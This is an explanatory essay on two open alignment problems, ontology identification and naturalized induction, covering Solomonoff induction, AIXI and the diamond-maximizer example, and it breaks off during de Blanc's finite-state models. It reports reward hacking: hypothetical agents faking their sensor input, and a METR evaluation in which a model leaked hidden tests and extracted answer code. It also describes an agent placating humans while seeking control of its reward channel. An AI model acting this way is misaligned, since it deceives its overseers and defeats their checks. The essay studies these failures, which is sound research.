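# Ontology identification and naturalized induction as research priorities for aligned AI

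## The two problems and the ideal learners they started from

Ontology identification and naturalized induction are open problems in the theory of artificial intelligence that arise when a system has to learn what the world is like and act in it to reach a goal. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of the system's world model correspond to the things its goal refers to, when the designers did not foresee the model's terms. Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn from data while treating itself, its data and its beliefs as parts of the physical world. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, posed both problems between 2011 and 2015. They expected that designers would have to understand both before they could trust a smarter-than-human system with a goal.

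Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates ontology identification in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment. Programmers tell an AI to make diamonds, and they define diamond by how carbon atoms bind to each other. The AI then learns nuclear physics, and its new model of matter includes protons and neutrons but has no basic item called "carbon atom". A person would see at once what to count as diamond, but a program needs a rule for it, and nobody has written one. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates naturalized induction with a game in which an agent can win a large prize by doing a long computation, but the computation heats its processor, and too much heat destroys the prize. To play well, the agent has to know that its own thinking is a physical event with physical effects.

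### Agents, models and goals

De Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), defines an *agent* as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Its *world-model* is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. The *ontology* is the kinds of things and states that the model consists of, such as atoms with positions and speeds, or rooms with temperatures. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to maximize its expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. An action with a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers a sure outcome worth 4.

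A problem arises when an agent's utility function is defined in terms of one ontology and the agent then adopts another. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function is effectively a function of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The old goal is no longer well defined, and the agent cannot plan until something determines what the goal means in the new model.

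One could avoid the crisis by forbidding the agent to change its ontology, but de Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. A second difficulty is that a programmer who assigns utilities to states by hand has to understand those states. This is usually possible if the programmer designed the ontology, but much less certain if the agent learned it from experience.

### Solomonoff induction

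Both problems began as criticisms of a theory of ideal learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Soares presents the theory as a prediction game in a universe made up of an agent and an environment. On each turn, the agent states the probability that the next bit will be a 1, and then the environment outputs that bit.

Solomonoff allowed the environment to be any computer program that prints bits and cannot erase them. Formally, these programs are Turing machines (mathematical models of computers with unlimited memory) whose output tape only moves forward. They cover every rule that a computer could follow, however long.

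The agent's score on a given program is logarithmic. If it gave probability $p$ to the bit that then appeared, it receives $\log p$. With logarithms to base 2, full confidence in the right bit scores 0, an even bet scores −1, and a probability of 0.01 for what actually happened scores about −6.6. Write $M_t$ for the bit that program $M$ prints on turn $t$, and $A_t$ for the probability of a 1 that agent $A$ announced. The total is

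$$S_M(A) = \sum_t M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t).$$

Since $M_t$ is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms counts on any turn.

It remains to say how much each program matters. If a single environment decided the score, the winner would be an agent with that environment written into it in advance, which is not learning. Solomonoff's theory counts all programs and gives short ones more weight. Soares traces the idea to William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and he adds an argument from counting: there are $2^N$ possible explanations of $N$ bits, so any particular long one must get less probability than a short one. One fixes a universal machine $U$, a machine that can run every program, and gives $M$ the weight $2^{-\langle M \rangle}$, where $\langle M \rangle$ is the number of bits it takes to specify $M$ to $U$. Each extra bit halves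 the weight. The agent's overall score is then

$$SI(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, S_M(A).$$

*Solomonoff induction* is the ideal way to play. The agent starts with every program at its weight. After each bit, it removes every program that printed a different bit or nothing. The probability it gives to the next bit being a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs about to print a 1.

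Suppose, for example, that after some data only three programs survive, with lengths of 3, 5 and 8 bits. (In the full theory infinitely many survive.) Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, or 32, 8 and 1 parts in 256. Dividing each by the total of 41 parts gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the 3-bit program prints a 1 next and the other two print a 0, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.78 to a 1. If a 1 comes, the agent scores about −0.36 and drops the two longer programs. If a 0 comes, it scores about −2.19 and drops the 3-bit program, and the 5-bit program's probability rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. The 5-bit program is still 8 times as probable as the 8-bit program, because data only eliminate programs and the relative weights of the survivors depend entirely on their lengths.

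Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable probability distribution generates the bits. When the environment is a single program, the reason is clear without the full proof. If the true program is $n$ bits long, it starts with weight $2^{-n}$ and no observation removes it. The agent therefore never gives the whole true sequence a probability below $2^{-n}$, so its total score never falls below $-n$. If the 8-bit program is the true one, the agent can lose at most 8 points in total, and the wrong guess above accounts for 2.19 of them.

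The guarantee requires that the true environment be among the programs on the list, an assumption called *realizability*, and that the procedure can be run. The second condition cannot be met. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because the list is infinite and no general method exists for determining whether a program will ever print its next bit.

### AIXI and its bounded version

Solomonoff's agent only watches, but the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an agent that acts, called AIXI, which he first set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). An environment is now a program that takes the list of the agent's actions so far and computes the next observation. Each observation consists of ordinary data, such as a camera image, and a number called the *reward*. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible.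 In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter explains that the reward comes from outside the agent because humans will eventually be the environment it communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

AIXI learns as a Solomonoff inductor does, by dropping programs that contradict its history. It chooses by looking ahead to a fixed horizon. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for its action $a_k$ on turn $k$, where $m$ is the last turn it considers:

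$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$, of length $\ell(q)$, that would output exactly this series of observations and rewards given this series of actions. The bracket is the total reward from now to the horizon. The alternating sums and maxima work back from turn $m$ to the present, averaging over what the agent might see and taking the best action in each case.

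Take the three surviving programs once more, now as environments with two buttons. The left button pays 0.15 in all of them. The right button pays 0.5 in the two longer ones and nothing in the 3-bit one. With one turn to go, AIXI presses left, because the right button is worth only 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. With two turns to go, it presses right. If the button pays, AIXI presses it again and ends with 1; if it does not, AIXI falls back on the left button and ends with 0.15. That comes to 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.15, or about 0.34, against 0.30 for pressing left twice. Nobody had to program curiosity into the agent. Demski and Garrabrant note that a concern for future reward can by itself lead AIXI to explore. (Soares describes AIXI more simply, as comparing fixed sequences of actions. In this example that would give the wrong first move, since the gain comes from choosing the second press after seeing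 the result of the first.)

The horizon is the least satisfying part of AIXI. Soares imagines a button that reduces reward by 1 when pressed, adds 10 after $h$ steps and subtracts 100 one step later. AIXI with a horizon of $h$ steps keeps pressing it forever, because the penalty always comes one step past the horizon. Soares treats this as a minor quibble, and neither of the two problems depends on it.

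From the same ingredients Shane Legg and Hutter built a measure of how intelligent an agent is, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Let $R_M(A)$ be the total reward that agent $A$ collects in environment $M$. To stop any environment from dominating the result through lavish payments, they admit only those whose rewards add up to between 0 and 1 for every agent. The *Legg-Hutter score* is

$$LH(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \, R_M(A).$$

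Success in one 3-bit environment counts as much as equal success in thirty-two 8-bit environments. Apart from small qualifications such as the horizon, AIXI shows how an agent could score highly.

Like the induction it uses, AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. He argues that it is more intelligent, in a formal sense he defines, than any other agent within the same bounds. AIXI-tl is computable in principle, but its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. Even if programs are limited to 1,000 bits, which is very short, $t$ is multiplied by a 302-digit number.

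### Why begin with machines that nobody can build

One defence of studying AI safety with machines that could not exist is Hutter's argument that unlimited computing power does not make AI trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, since a program could search every game to its end, but it would not tell anyone how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. An ideal like AIXI is a proposed definition of the problem. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter likewise called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, using the quotation marks himself, and described it as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add the practical argument that without a precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build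 it cannot reliably measure their progress, though they concede that turning an uncomputable measure into a usable test is not straightforward.

Soares also values such ideals but draws a different lesson from them. Solomonoff's problem gave computer science lasting tools, including the simplicity weighting and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex a string is by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Soares hopes that stating the problem a real agent faces just as exactly would yield similar tools. He also claims that if Hutter had stated the right problem, building general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI. This claim explains why MIRI's researchers spent so much effort on AIXI. But Soares thinks Hutter stated the wrong problem, because it leaves out things that unlimited computing power would not supply. He finds an unbounded ideal useful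 for identifying them because limited computing power cannot explain its failures.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the Legg-Hutter definition's effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but objects to Occam's razor as a reason for the definition. The objection has some force. A learner that favours short programs does well where short programs generate the data, and the choice of universal machine changes which programs are short. However, replacing the weights $2^{-\langle M \rangle}$ with any others would leave both of the problems that concern MIRI, because the problems come from a different part of the construction.

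### Separation and black boxes

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and the other carries observations and rewards back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read or alter. Theorists call an agent designed this way a *Cartesian agent*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is never an object in the game. They contrast it with an *embedded agent*, which, like every robot and computer, is part of the environment it reasons about and acts on.

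Naturalized induction is the problem of learning without this wall. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger treats Solomonoff induction as the standard idealization of a learner behind it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he argues that the wall, not the lack of computing power, disqualifies Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI. A working AIXI-tl would be a physical object that its surroundings could heat, damage or rewire, but its theory of the world allows for influence only through the two tapes. Hutter seems less worried. A commenter on Bensinger's post who had discussed the matter with Hutter reported that he thinks an agent with a camera would watch its own hand at work and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces its actions. That exception matters a good deal, because destroying that part would stop the agent from acting at all.

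Ontology identification starts from how AIXI represents the world outside it. AIXI judges a program that models this world only by whether its output matches the data, and the theory gives no meaning to what happens inside the program. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that the theory treats the programs as "black boxes". If a program perfectly predicts the images from a webcam, the designers know what the output stands for, but they have no general way to find the objects in front of the camera among the program's internal states. A goal for AIXI can therefore only be a function of its sensory input.

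De Blanc noted in 2011 that defining reward over sensor readings protects AIXI from ontological crises, since the list of possible readings stays the same however the agent's model of physics changes. He found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, one that the agent may learn to manipulate.

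The two faults come from the same design, but a theorist can study them separately. Yudkowsky gives his diamond-making agent unlimited computing power and a processor that nothing outside can affect, which mostly removes the problem of naturalized induction and leaves the problem of identifying the diamonds.

### How the two problems entered the literature

De Blanc's paper came first, in May 2011. He wrote it at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In an October 2013 conversation about strategy, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook, according to notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (*10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*). He posted his thoughts on naturalized induction on Facebook, and Rob Bensinger turned them into five posts on the forum LessWrong, starting with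 *Building Phenomenological Bridges* in late 2013 and ending in March 2014. Soares's report, the first to set the two problems side by side in formal terms, followed on 22 January 2015 as the fifth of six that laid out MIRI's research agenda (MIRI's *New report*). The Arbital pages date from the same period, and Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) posed the diamond task as an open problem in April 2015. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant gathered these questions under the name *embedded agency* and placed ontological crises among the problems of building a world-model small enough to fit inside the agent that uses it.

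## Finding the objects of a goal inside a world-model

### Goals about input and goals about the world

AIXI's goal is a function of the data it receives. Soares argues that designers can't count on more informative data to make this harmless. He gives the example of an agent that watches a video stream and is rewarded only when smiling human faces appear on the screen. An agent with a high Legg-Hutter score would very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Yudkowsky makes the same point on Arbital with an AIXI that is rewarded for seeing diamonds through a webcam. It could build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

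Suppose an agent can try to make a real diamond, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or hang up a picture of one, which works 99 per cent of the time. If its utility function assigns 1 to an image of a diamond in its input and 0 to anything else, the picture is worth 0.99 and the real attempt 0.6. If the function assigns 1 to a diamond in the room, the real attempt is still worth 0.6 and the picture is worth nothing. Two agents with these utility functions could have the same beliefs about cameras, pictures and diamonds and still act differently, without either making a mistake.

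Better sensors make deception harder, but they do not remove the incentive for it. An agent seeking a high score looks for the easiest arrangement that triggers the reward, and Soares compares the result to a Potemkin village, a fake settlement put up to impress a visitor. The agent does what its designers intended only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. To guarantee this, the designers would have to think of every alternative. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillates. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

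Humans could also hand out the rewards themselves and penalize any attempt to seize the reward channel. Soares expects this to work only for a time, because once a capable agent learns that humans control the channel, its best strategy is to keep them content while it looks for a way to take control permanently.

Recent AI systems also sometimes raise a score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. In June, METR (2026), a research organization that tests what AI models can do, reported an example in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*. METR tried to estimate the OpenAI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information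 about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours if it discards them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

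The figures show how far a score can diverge from the work behind it, but they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol has a goal about scores or about its own input. METR designed its tests to measure capability rather than alignment, and believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats. A model might cheat because training rewarded similar shortcuts, without having the kind of stable goal that Soares gives his agent.

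The alternative is to define utility over the world as the agent's model describes it. A diamond-making agent would then value an action $a$ at

$$V(a) = \sum_q P(q)\, D(q, a),$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability of hypothesis $q$ given the data so far, and $D(q,a)$ is the amount of diamond that will exist if $q$ is true and the agent does $a$. Bill Hibbard proposed a design of this type in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent first infers a model of its environment from its interactions and then computes utility from the model. Such an agent has no reason to hang up a picture, provided that its model distinguishes pictures from diamonds. But the designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard therefore has them write specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in what it has learned. The difficulty is now to say what $D$ is.

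### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky chose diamonds as his example on Arbital because they seem easy to define. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it is covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares adds up the number of such atoms over time, so a diamond that lasts two years counts twice as much as one that lasts a year. If the goal were human flourishing, the designers would also have to work out what flourishing is. With diamonds, they already know what they want, so any remaining difficulty comes from connecting the goal to the world-model. Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot solve the problem for diamonds probably cannot solve it for more complicated values.

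The designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, which Yudkowsky calls an unknown substrate. A carbon nucleus contains six protons, a proton contains quarks, and quarks may contain something that nobody has discovered. Alternatively, the designers may know exactly what diamonds are physically but not how the agent's model represents them, which he calls an unknown representation.

AIXI-tl, the bounded version of AIXI, is an extreme case of unknown representation because its programs can describe the world in any format. One program might store a position for each atom, another might store a table of densities, and a third might compress its data so heavily that no part of its memory corresponds to any one atom. Yudkowsky imagines a program that predicts the webcam by simulating a large universe, finding an advanced civilization in it and getting that civilization to make the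 predictions. To count diamonds with this program, $D$ would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thinking and locate its concept of diamond, if it has one. Even then, the count would be available only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there was in the world outside the simulation.

### AIXI-atomic

Designers could try to avoid this by allowing only hypotheses in a format that they understand. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclear physics. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulation represents an atom as a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can then write $D$ in one line that counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four type-6 atoms.

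Yudkowsky sets aside two complications. Classical physics gets some observable phenomena wrong, so he lets the simulations include whatever special rules they need to reproduce everything the programmers have seen. The agent also cannot determine from a simulated universe alone where it is located, or which movements of atoms it will experience as an image, so he puts a single, infinitely powerful computer in each universe and gives the agent a simple function that turns simulated light on the webcam into image data.

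AIXI-atomic learns and looks ahead as AIXI does, but it counts diamond instead of reward. For each available action, it averages the counts from its simulated universes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose this agent runs in the real universe, and its instruments start to return the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. The format of its hypotheses does not allow matter to consist of nuclei and electrons that obey quantum mechanics, but it does allow classical atoms to form a computer that simulates quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky therefore expects the simplest atomic universe that fits the data to contain an enormous computer of this kind, which controls the webcam based on the simulation.

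This odd hypothesis would win because shorter hypotheses get more weight. The main rival is an ordinary atomic universe in which the atoms happen to start in just the right positions to produce each surprising result. Suppose each surprising result adds 1 bit to the description of these positions, while the giant computer and its quantum program add 10,000 bits once. After 5,000 results, the coincidences are still the shorter explanation. After 10,020 results, they are 20 bits longer, and the giant computer is about a million times more probable. An inductor with no restriction on its hypotheses would prefer a universe that simply follows quantum mechanics, with no computer around it. AIXI-atomic cannot, because the true environment is not among its hypotheses, which means realizability has failed.

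The agent may still predict its webcam data very well, but its choice of actions goes wrong. In its best hypothesis, the carbon that people can see and touch is a pattern of data inside the giant computer and contains no type-6 objects. $D$ counts only the diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, so AIXI-atomic picks its actions for their effect on that universe. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what behaviour this would imply. There is no reason to expect it to include making diamonds.

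Adding quantum hypotheses to the list would not be enough to repair this. Suppose the agent also considers universes made of quarks, but $D$ finds no type-6 objects in them and returns the same number $c$ whatever the agent does. Let $p$ be the probability that the universe is one of the atomic ones, and let $V_A(a)$ be the expected amount of diamond from action $a$ if it is. Then

$$V(a) = p\,V_A(a) + (1-p)\,c.$$

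The second term is the same for every action, since no action changes which laws of physics hold. The agent therefore ranks actions by $V_A(a)$ as long as $p$ is above zero, however small. If $p$ is one in a million and $c$ is 0, an action worth 10 in the atomic universes has a value of 0.00001 and one worth 4 has a value of 0.000004, so the agent takes the first. AIXI-atomic, which gives quark universes a probability of zero, makes the same choice.

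Yudkowsky concludes that one can describe AIXI-atomic equally well as believing only in fundamental carbon atoms or as caring only about them. An agent can therefore have correct beliefs about modern physics and still act like one that rejects it. Testing the agent's predictions would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in $D$.

Programmers today could write $D$ in terms of quantum fields, but Yudkowsky notes that people have known about them for less than a century and that something else may underlie them. He wants a design that does not depend on knowing the final physics, or at least wants designers to warn clearly if their system does.

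### Rebinding a utility function

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep making diamonds. Redefining a utility function's terms in this way to fit a new ontology is called *utility rebinding*. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that nobody had yet proposed a formula for producing this common-sense result, although in 2011 de Blanc had suggested a method of translating utilities between simple models.

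In the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is a collection of problems of different difficulty and that researchers should start with the easy ones. The easiest are changes in the level of detail where a law, which philosophers of science call a bridge law, connects the old category to a new one. For example, the molecular theory of heat relates temperature to the motion of molecules. An agent that has to keep a room at 20 degrees could use this bridge law to state its goal in terms of molecules.

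Pärnpuu expects more trouble when one category corresponds to many different things at a lower level. For example, a human and a chimpanzee may both feel pain although their brains differ. In other cases, no rebinding can be right. If a man tells an agent to find his sister and the agent learns that he has no sister, a better model of the world will not give the goal an object.

Sorting the cases like this would help researchers choose what to test, but a bridge law leaves part of the problem unsolved. An agent that discovers nuclear physics will probably also discover how nuclei explain chemistry, so its world-model will contain the bridge law. But believing the law does not change $D$, which will keep counting type-6 objects until something rewrites it. The designers still have to specify when that happens and which law to use.

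Rebinding may also require answering a question that did not arise in the old ontology. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. An agent that did not know about neutrons could not have had a policy on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

Which isotopes count as carbon affects what a diamond-maximizing agent would do. About 1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If only carbon with six neutrons counts, then an atom counts as diamond only if it and its four neighbours all have six, and about 5 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond fail this test. The agent would then have a reason to purify all the carbon it could get. If carbon-14 also counts, the agent has to allow for its slow radioactive decay into nitrogen.

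Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether people should care about chimpanzees as they care about each other. People are used to valuing whole human minds. They then learn that minds have parts, and that a chimpanzee has some of them: it can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, they would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities makes that decision, even if they never thought about chimpanzees.

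A formula for rebinding would therefore have to contain some value judgements or get them from somewhere. Yudkowsky suggests separating out a part of the problem that needs none. One could first ask how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon had only one isotope, and then how it could recognize edge cases and ask about them.

He also sees a human version of the failure in people who learn that everything consists of atoms and wonder whether love or free will can still exist. In his account, human desires evolved to respond to the brain's own representations of things such as people and colours. Imagining a cloud of atoms does not trigger those desires, so the person concludes that a world of atoms contains nothing of value. AIXI-atomic likewise treats a diamond made of protons and neutrons as worthless. The analogy is loose, and most people still care about their friends after learning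 chemistry. That suggests that rebinding is possible for minds like ours, but it does not show how to build it into a machine.

### Maps with several levels

AIXI-atomic simulates every atom, which no real agent could do. A realistic agent would know that an aeroplane is made of atoms but would model the shape of the wings when working on aerodynamics. It would model atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. Yudkowsky calls such a world-model a multi-level map.

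A multi-level map might make rebinding easier. The designers could attach the goal to a high-level concept, such as the hard, sparkling material in certain rings and drill bits, and let the agent revise its lower-level account of what the material is made of. When the agent discovered nuclear physics, its map would already link "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons", and that link could connect the goal to the new description.

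No theory explains how these multi-level maps work. In ordinary probability theory, one lists the possible states of the world and divides the probability among them. An agent with a multi-level map has several partial descriptions of the same thing, and they have to agree even though the agent never works out the most detailed one in full. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with these maps, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

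He suggests trying two levels first, perhaps with a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The high-level model of the circuit is arithmetic, in which 1 plus 1 gives 0 and carries 1. The low-level model is two logic gates, one that outputs a 1 when exactly one input is 1 and another that outputs a 1 when both are. The theory would have to let the agent use the arithmetic without tracing every gate, but examine the gates when necessary, for instance to explain a wrong sum. The theory would also have to allow for uncertainty, such as a gate that sometimes fails. And the agent would have to learn from evidence which two-level maps are likely, because a theory that worked only for one handwritten map would be of little use.

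Real agents will also change how they represent diamonds long before they discover new physics. An agent might find, for example, that it can save memory by replacing a list of the atoms in a crystal with a single entry for the material, volume and number of defects. Its physics has not changed, and its predictions are almost the same. But the model no longer contains any type-6 objects, so $D$ returns zero for a world full of diamonds. Yudkowsky concludes that designers would run into ontology identification well before their system did any original physics. Any system that learns to represent things more efficiently could have this problem, which makes it much less exotic than the story about AIXI-atomic suggests.

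Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that ontology identification had not yet become a practical problem. Programmers either designed the representation and kept it fixed, or let it change while they controlled the parameters and tested the results. He expected these manual solutions to become harder as systems learned more and acted with less supervision.

### Ways to find the diamonds

One possible remedy is to write hypotheses in a language that lets designers find things in them but can still describe any world that a computer could simulate. Arbital gives dynamic Bayesian networks as a deliberately unrealistic example. These represent a situation as a set of variables that influence each other from one moment to the next, and Yudkowsky believes that they can represent any Turing machine with limited memory. Because they record causes and effects explicitly, a program can look up what caused a webcam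 image, which it cannot do in an arbitrary Turing machine. A richer language might also have objects and categories. Yudkowsky hopes that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would then already include diamond as a category.

A language that can express any computation can also express a network that simulates some other program, which in turn simulates the world. If the language has no natural description of the real world, such a nested simulation may be the simplest hypothesis available, and the diamonds are hidden again, as they were in AIXI-atomic's giant computer. The remedy therefore depends on the language suiting the world, including the parts nobody has discovered yet.

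Even if the world-model were in a readable language, the designers would not know in advance which of perhaps a million categories represented diamond. They could search for it by its structure. Yudkowsky sketches a description of carbon as something made of three kinds of small things, six of each, which shares things of one kind with four similar neighbours arranged in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed.

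The search results depend heavily on how the description is worded. If the designers asked only for things bound to four similar things, the search would also return silicon, whose crystals have the same structure as diamond. Yudkowsky's fuller description excludes silicon, but it requires six neutrons, so it also excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14 without anyone having discussed whether those isotopes should count. The search would also find nothing in a model that lacked separate entries for electrons and neutrons, as an efficient multi-level map might.

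Yudkowsky proposes a small-scale test of the idea in which an agent would learn a dynamic Bayesian network of a simple environment. The agent's goal would concern something it does not sense directly, such as the cause of the cause of its data. A program would have to find that thing in the learned network, and the agent would then try to optimize it. Harder versions would give the agent information that changes its model, or use an environment in which several models fit the data but place the valuable objects in different locations.

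Designers could also specify diamonds by example, giving the agent labelled pictures and defining diamonds as whatever caused them. Unlike an agent rewarded for seeing pictures of diamonds, this one would gain nothing by making more, because the labelled pictures already exist. But a picture has many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the diamond that reflected it, the pressure underground that formed the diamond, and the laws of physics. Varied examples would rule some of these out. Pictures taken under different lamps make any particular light source a poor candidate, and pictures of glass labelled "not diamond" exclude sparkling objects in general. It is an open question how many examples would exclude everything else, particularly when the agent is looking for the easiest thing to make that qualifies. An advanced agent might also decide that the most probable cause of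 its data is someone simulating it, who could then manipulate its goal.

If a search program determines what the agent values, the agent may gain by influencing what the search finds. An agent that could get the program to identify sand as diamond would score highly with very little effort. Yudkowsky therefore wants an analysis showing that the agent will treat the identity and boundaries of the category as a historical fact that its later actions cannot change.

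### Asking the programmers

Any of these methods may return several candidates. Assigning each a probability and maximizing expected value can go badly wrong. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the goal refers to diamond and 1 per cent sure that it means quartz sand, and can produce a thousand units of sand for each unit of diamond. For the same effort, diamond has an expected value of 0.99 and sand 10, so the agent makes sand. Yudkowsky would rather have it ask its programmers, especially when the candidates call for different plans.

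To ask its programmers, however, the agent has to find them in its world-model. If its instructions define them as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify either the programmers or the diamonds, so it can't ask for a correction to its goal just when it needs one.

If the designers define an answer as text that arrives from a particular keyboard, the goal is again about input, and the agent could supply the text itself, as it could supply the photograph of smiling faces. A definition that let the programmers switch keyboards would require the agent to recognize the programmers in its model. Yudkowsky suggests that it might find them by looking for the causes of its own code. A causal model would make this easier, but the programmers' employer and software tools are also causes of the code.

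The programmers could also inspect the model themselves and reattach the goal after each change. This would work if they could read the updates fast enough, or if most updates left certain levels of the model unchanged. Yudkowsky thinks this might be feasible for a system that carries out instructions, runs on known algorithms and does not rewrite itself, so he counts ontology identification among the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice. The urgency of the problem therefore depends on whether people can still read the world-models of advanced systems.

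A commenter on the Arbital page called the problem an artifact of the diamond example. Because diamonds seem so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter considered this a dead end for real goals and very nearly one for diamonds. According to the commenter, the serious proposals at the time defined an AI's behaviour in terms of its perceptions and let it learn what words refer to. If such an AI adopted a new physics, the commenter argued, the process that had taught it what a programmer is could teach it again, or, more probably, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust automatically. Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way.

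The objection convincingly counters the idea of a sudden crisis. Chemists did not lose track of carbon when physicists discovered the nucleus, and a machine that had learned the concept from evidence should not lose track of it either. But learning from perceptions brings back the difficulty about the webcam. The AI might learn to refer to diamonds, or to whatever leads people to label a picture "diamond", and ordinary examples fit both. The difference would appear only when a capable agent found an easy way to produce the label without the diamond. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but objected to this way of describing and attacking it. On this view, the important question is which concepts a learning system forms, which researchers can investigate in trained neural networks.

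## Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

People go through ontological crises too. LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that many old goals no longer make sense, and has to work out new preferences. Nobody has written down the procedure people use for this. De Blanc tried to devise a procedure that a program could follow and tested it on a toy model of an agent in a corridor.

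De Blanc imagines programmers who specify a utility function on one model they understand. Before anyone turns the agent on, a program translates the function to every other model the agent might come to believe. Such an agent would not make the diamond maximizer's mistake of giving every universe of quarks the same value. To keep the problem simple, he considers only one old model, $O_0$, and one new model, $O_1$.

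### A map from new states to old ones

The old and new models are both *finite state models*. Each has a finite number of states, which the agent does not observe directly. On each turn, the agent takes an action, the model enters a state, and the agent senses a symbol. The state depends on the action and the previous state, and the symbol depends only on the current state. Both can be partly random. The possible actions and symbols are the same in every model, because de Blanc treats them as fixed features of the agent's body.

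A model with $n$ states and $s$ symbols has an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and one $s \times n$ output matrix $A$. Column $j$ of $T^x$ lists the probabilities of the next state if the current one is $j$, and column $j$ of $A$ lists the probabilities of the symbols in state $j$. A subscript 0 or 1 shows which model a matrix belongs to.

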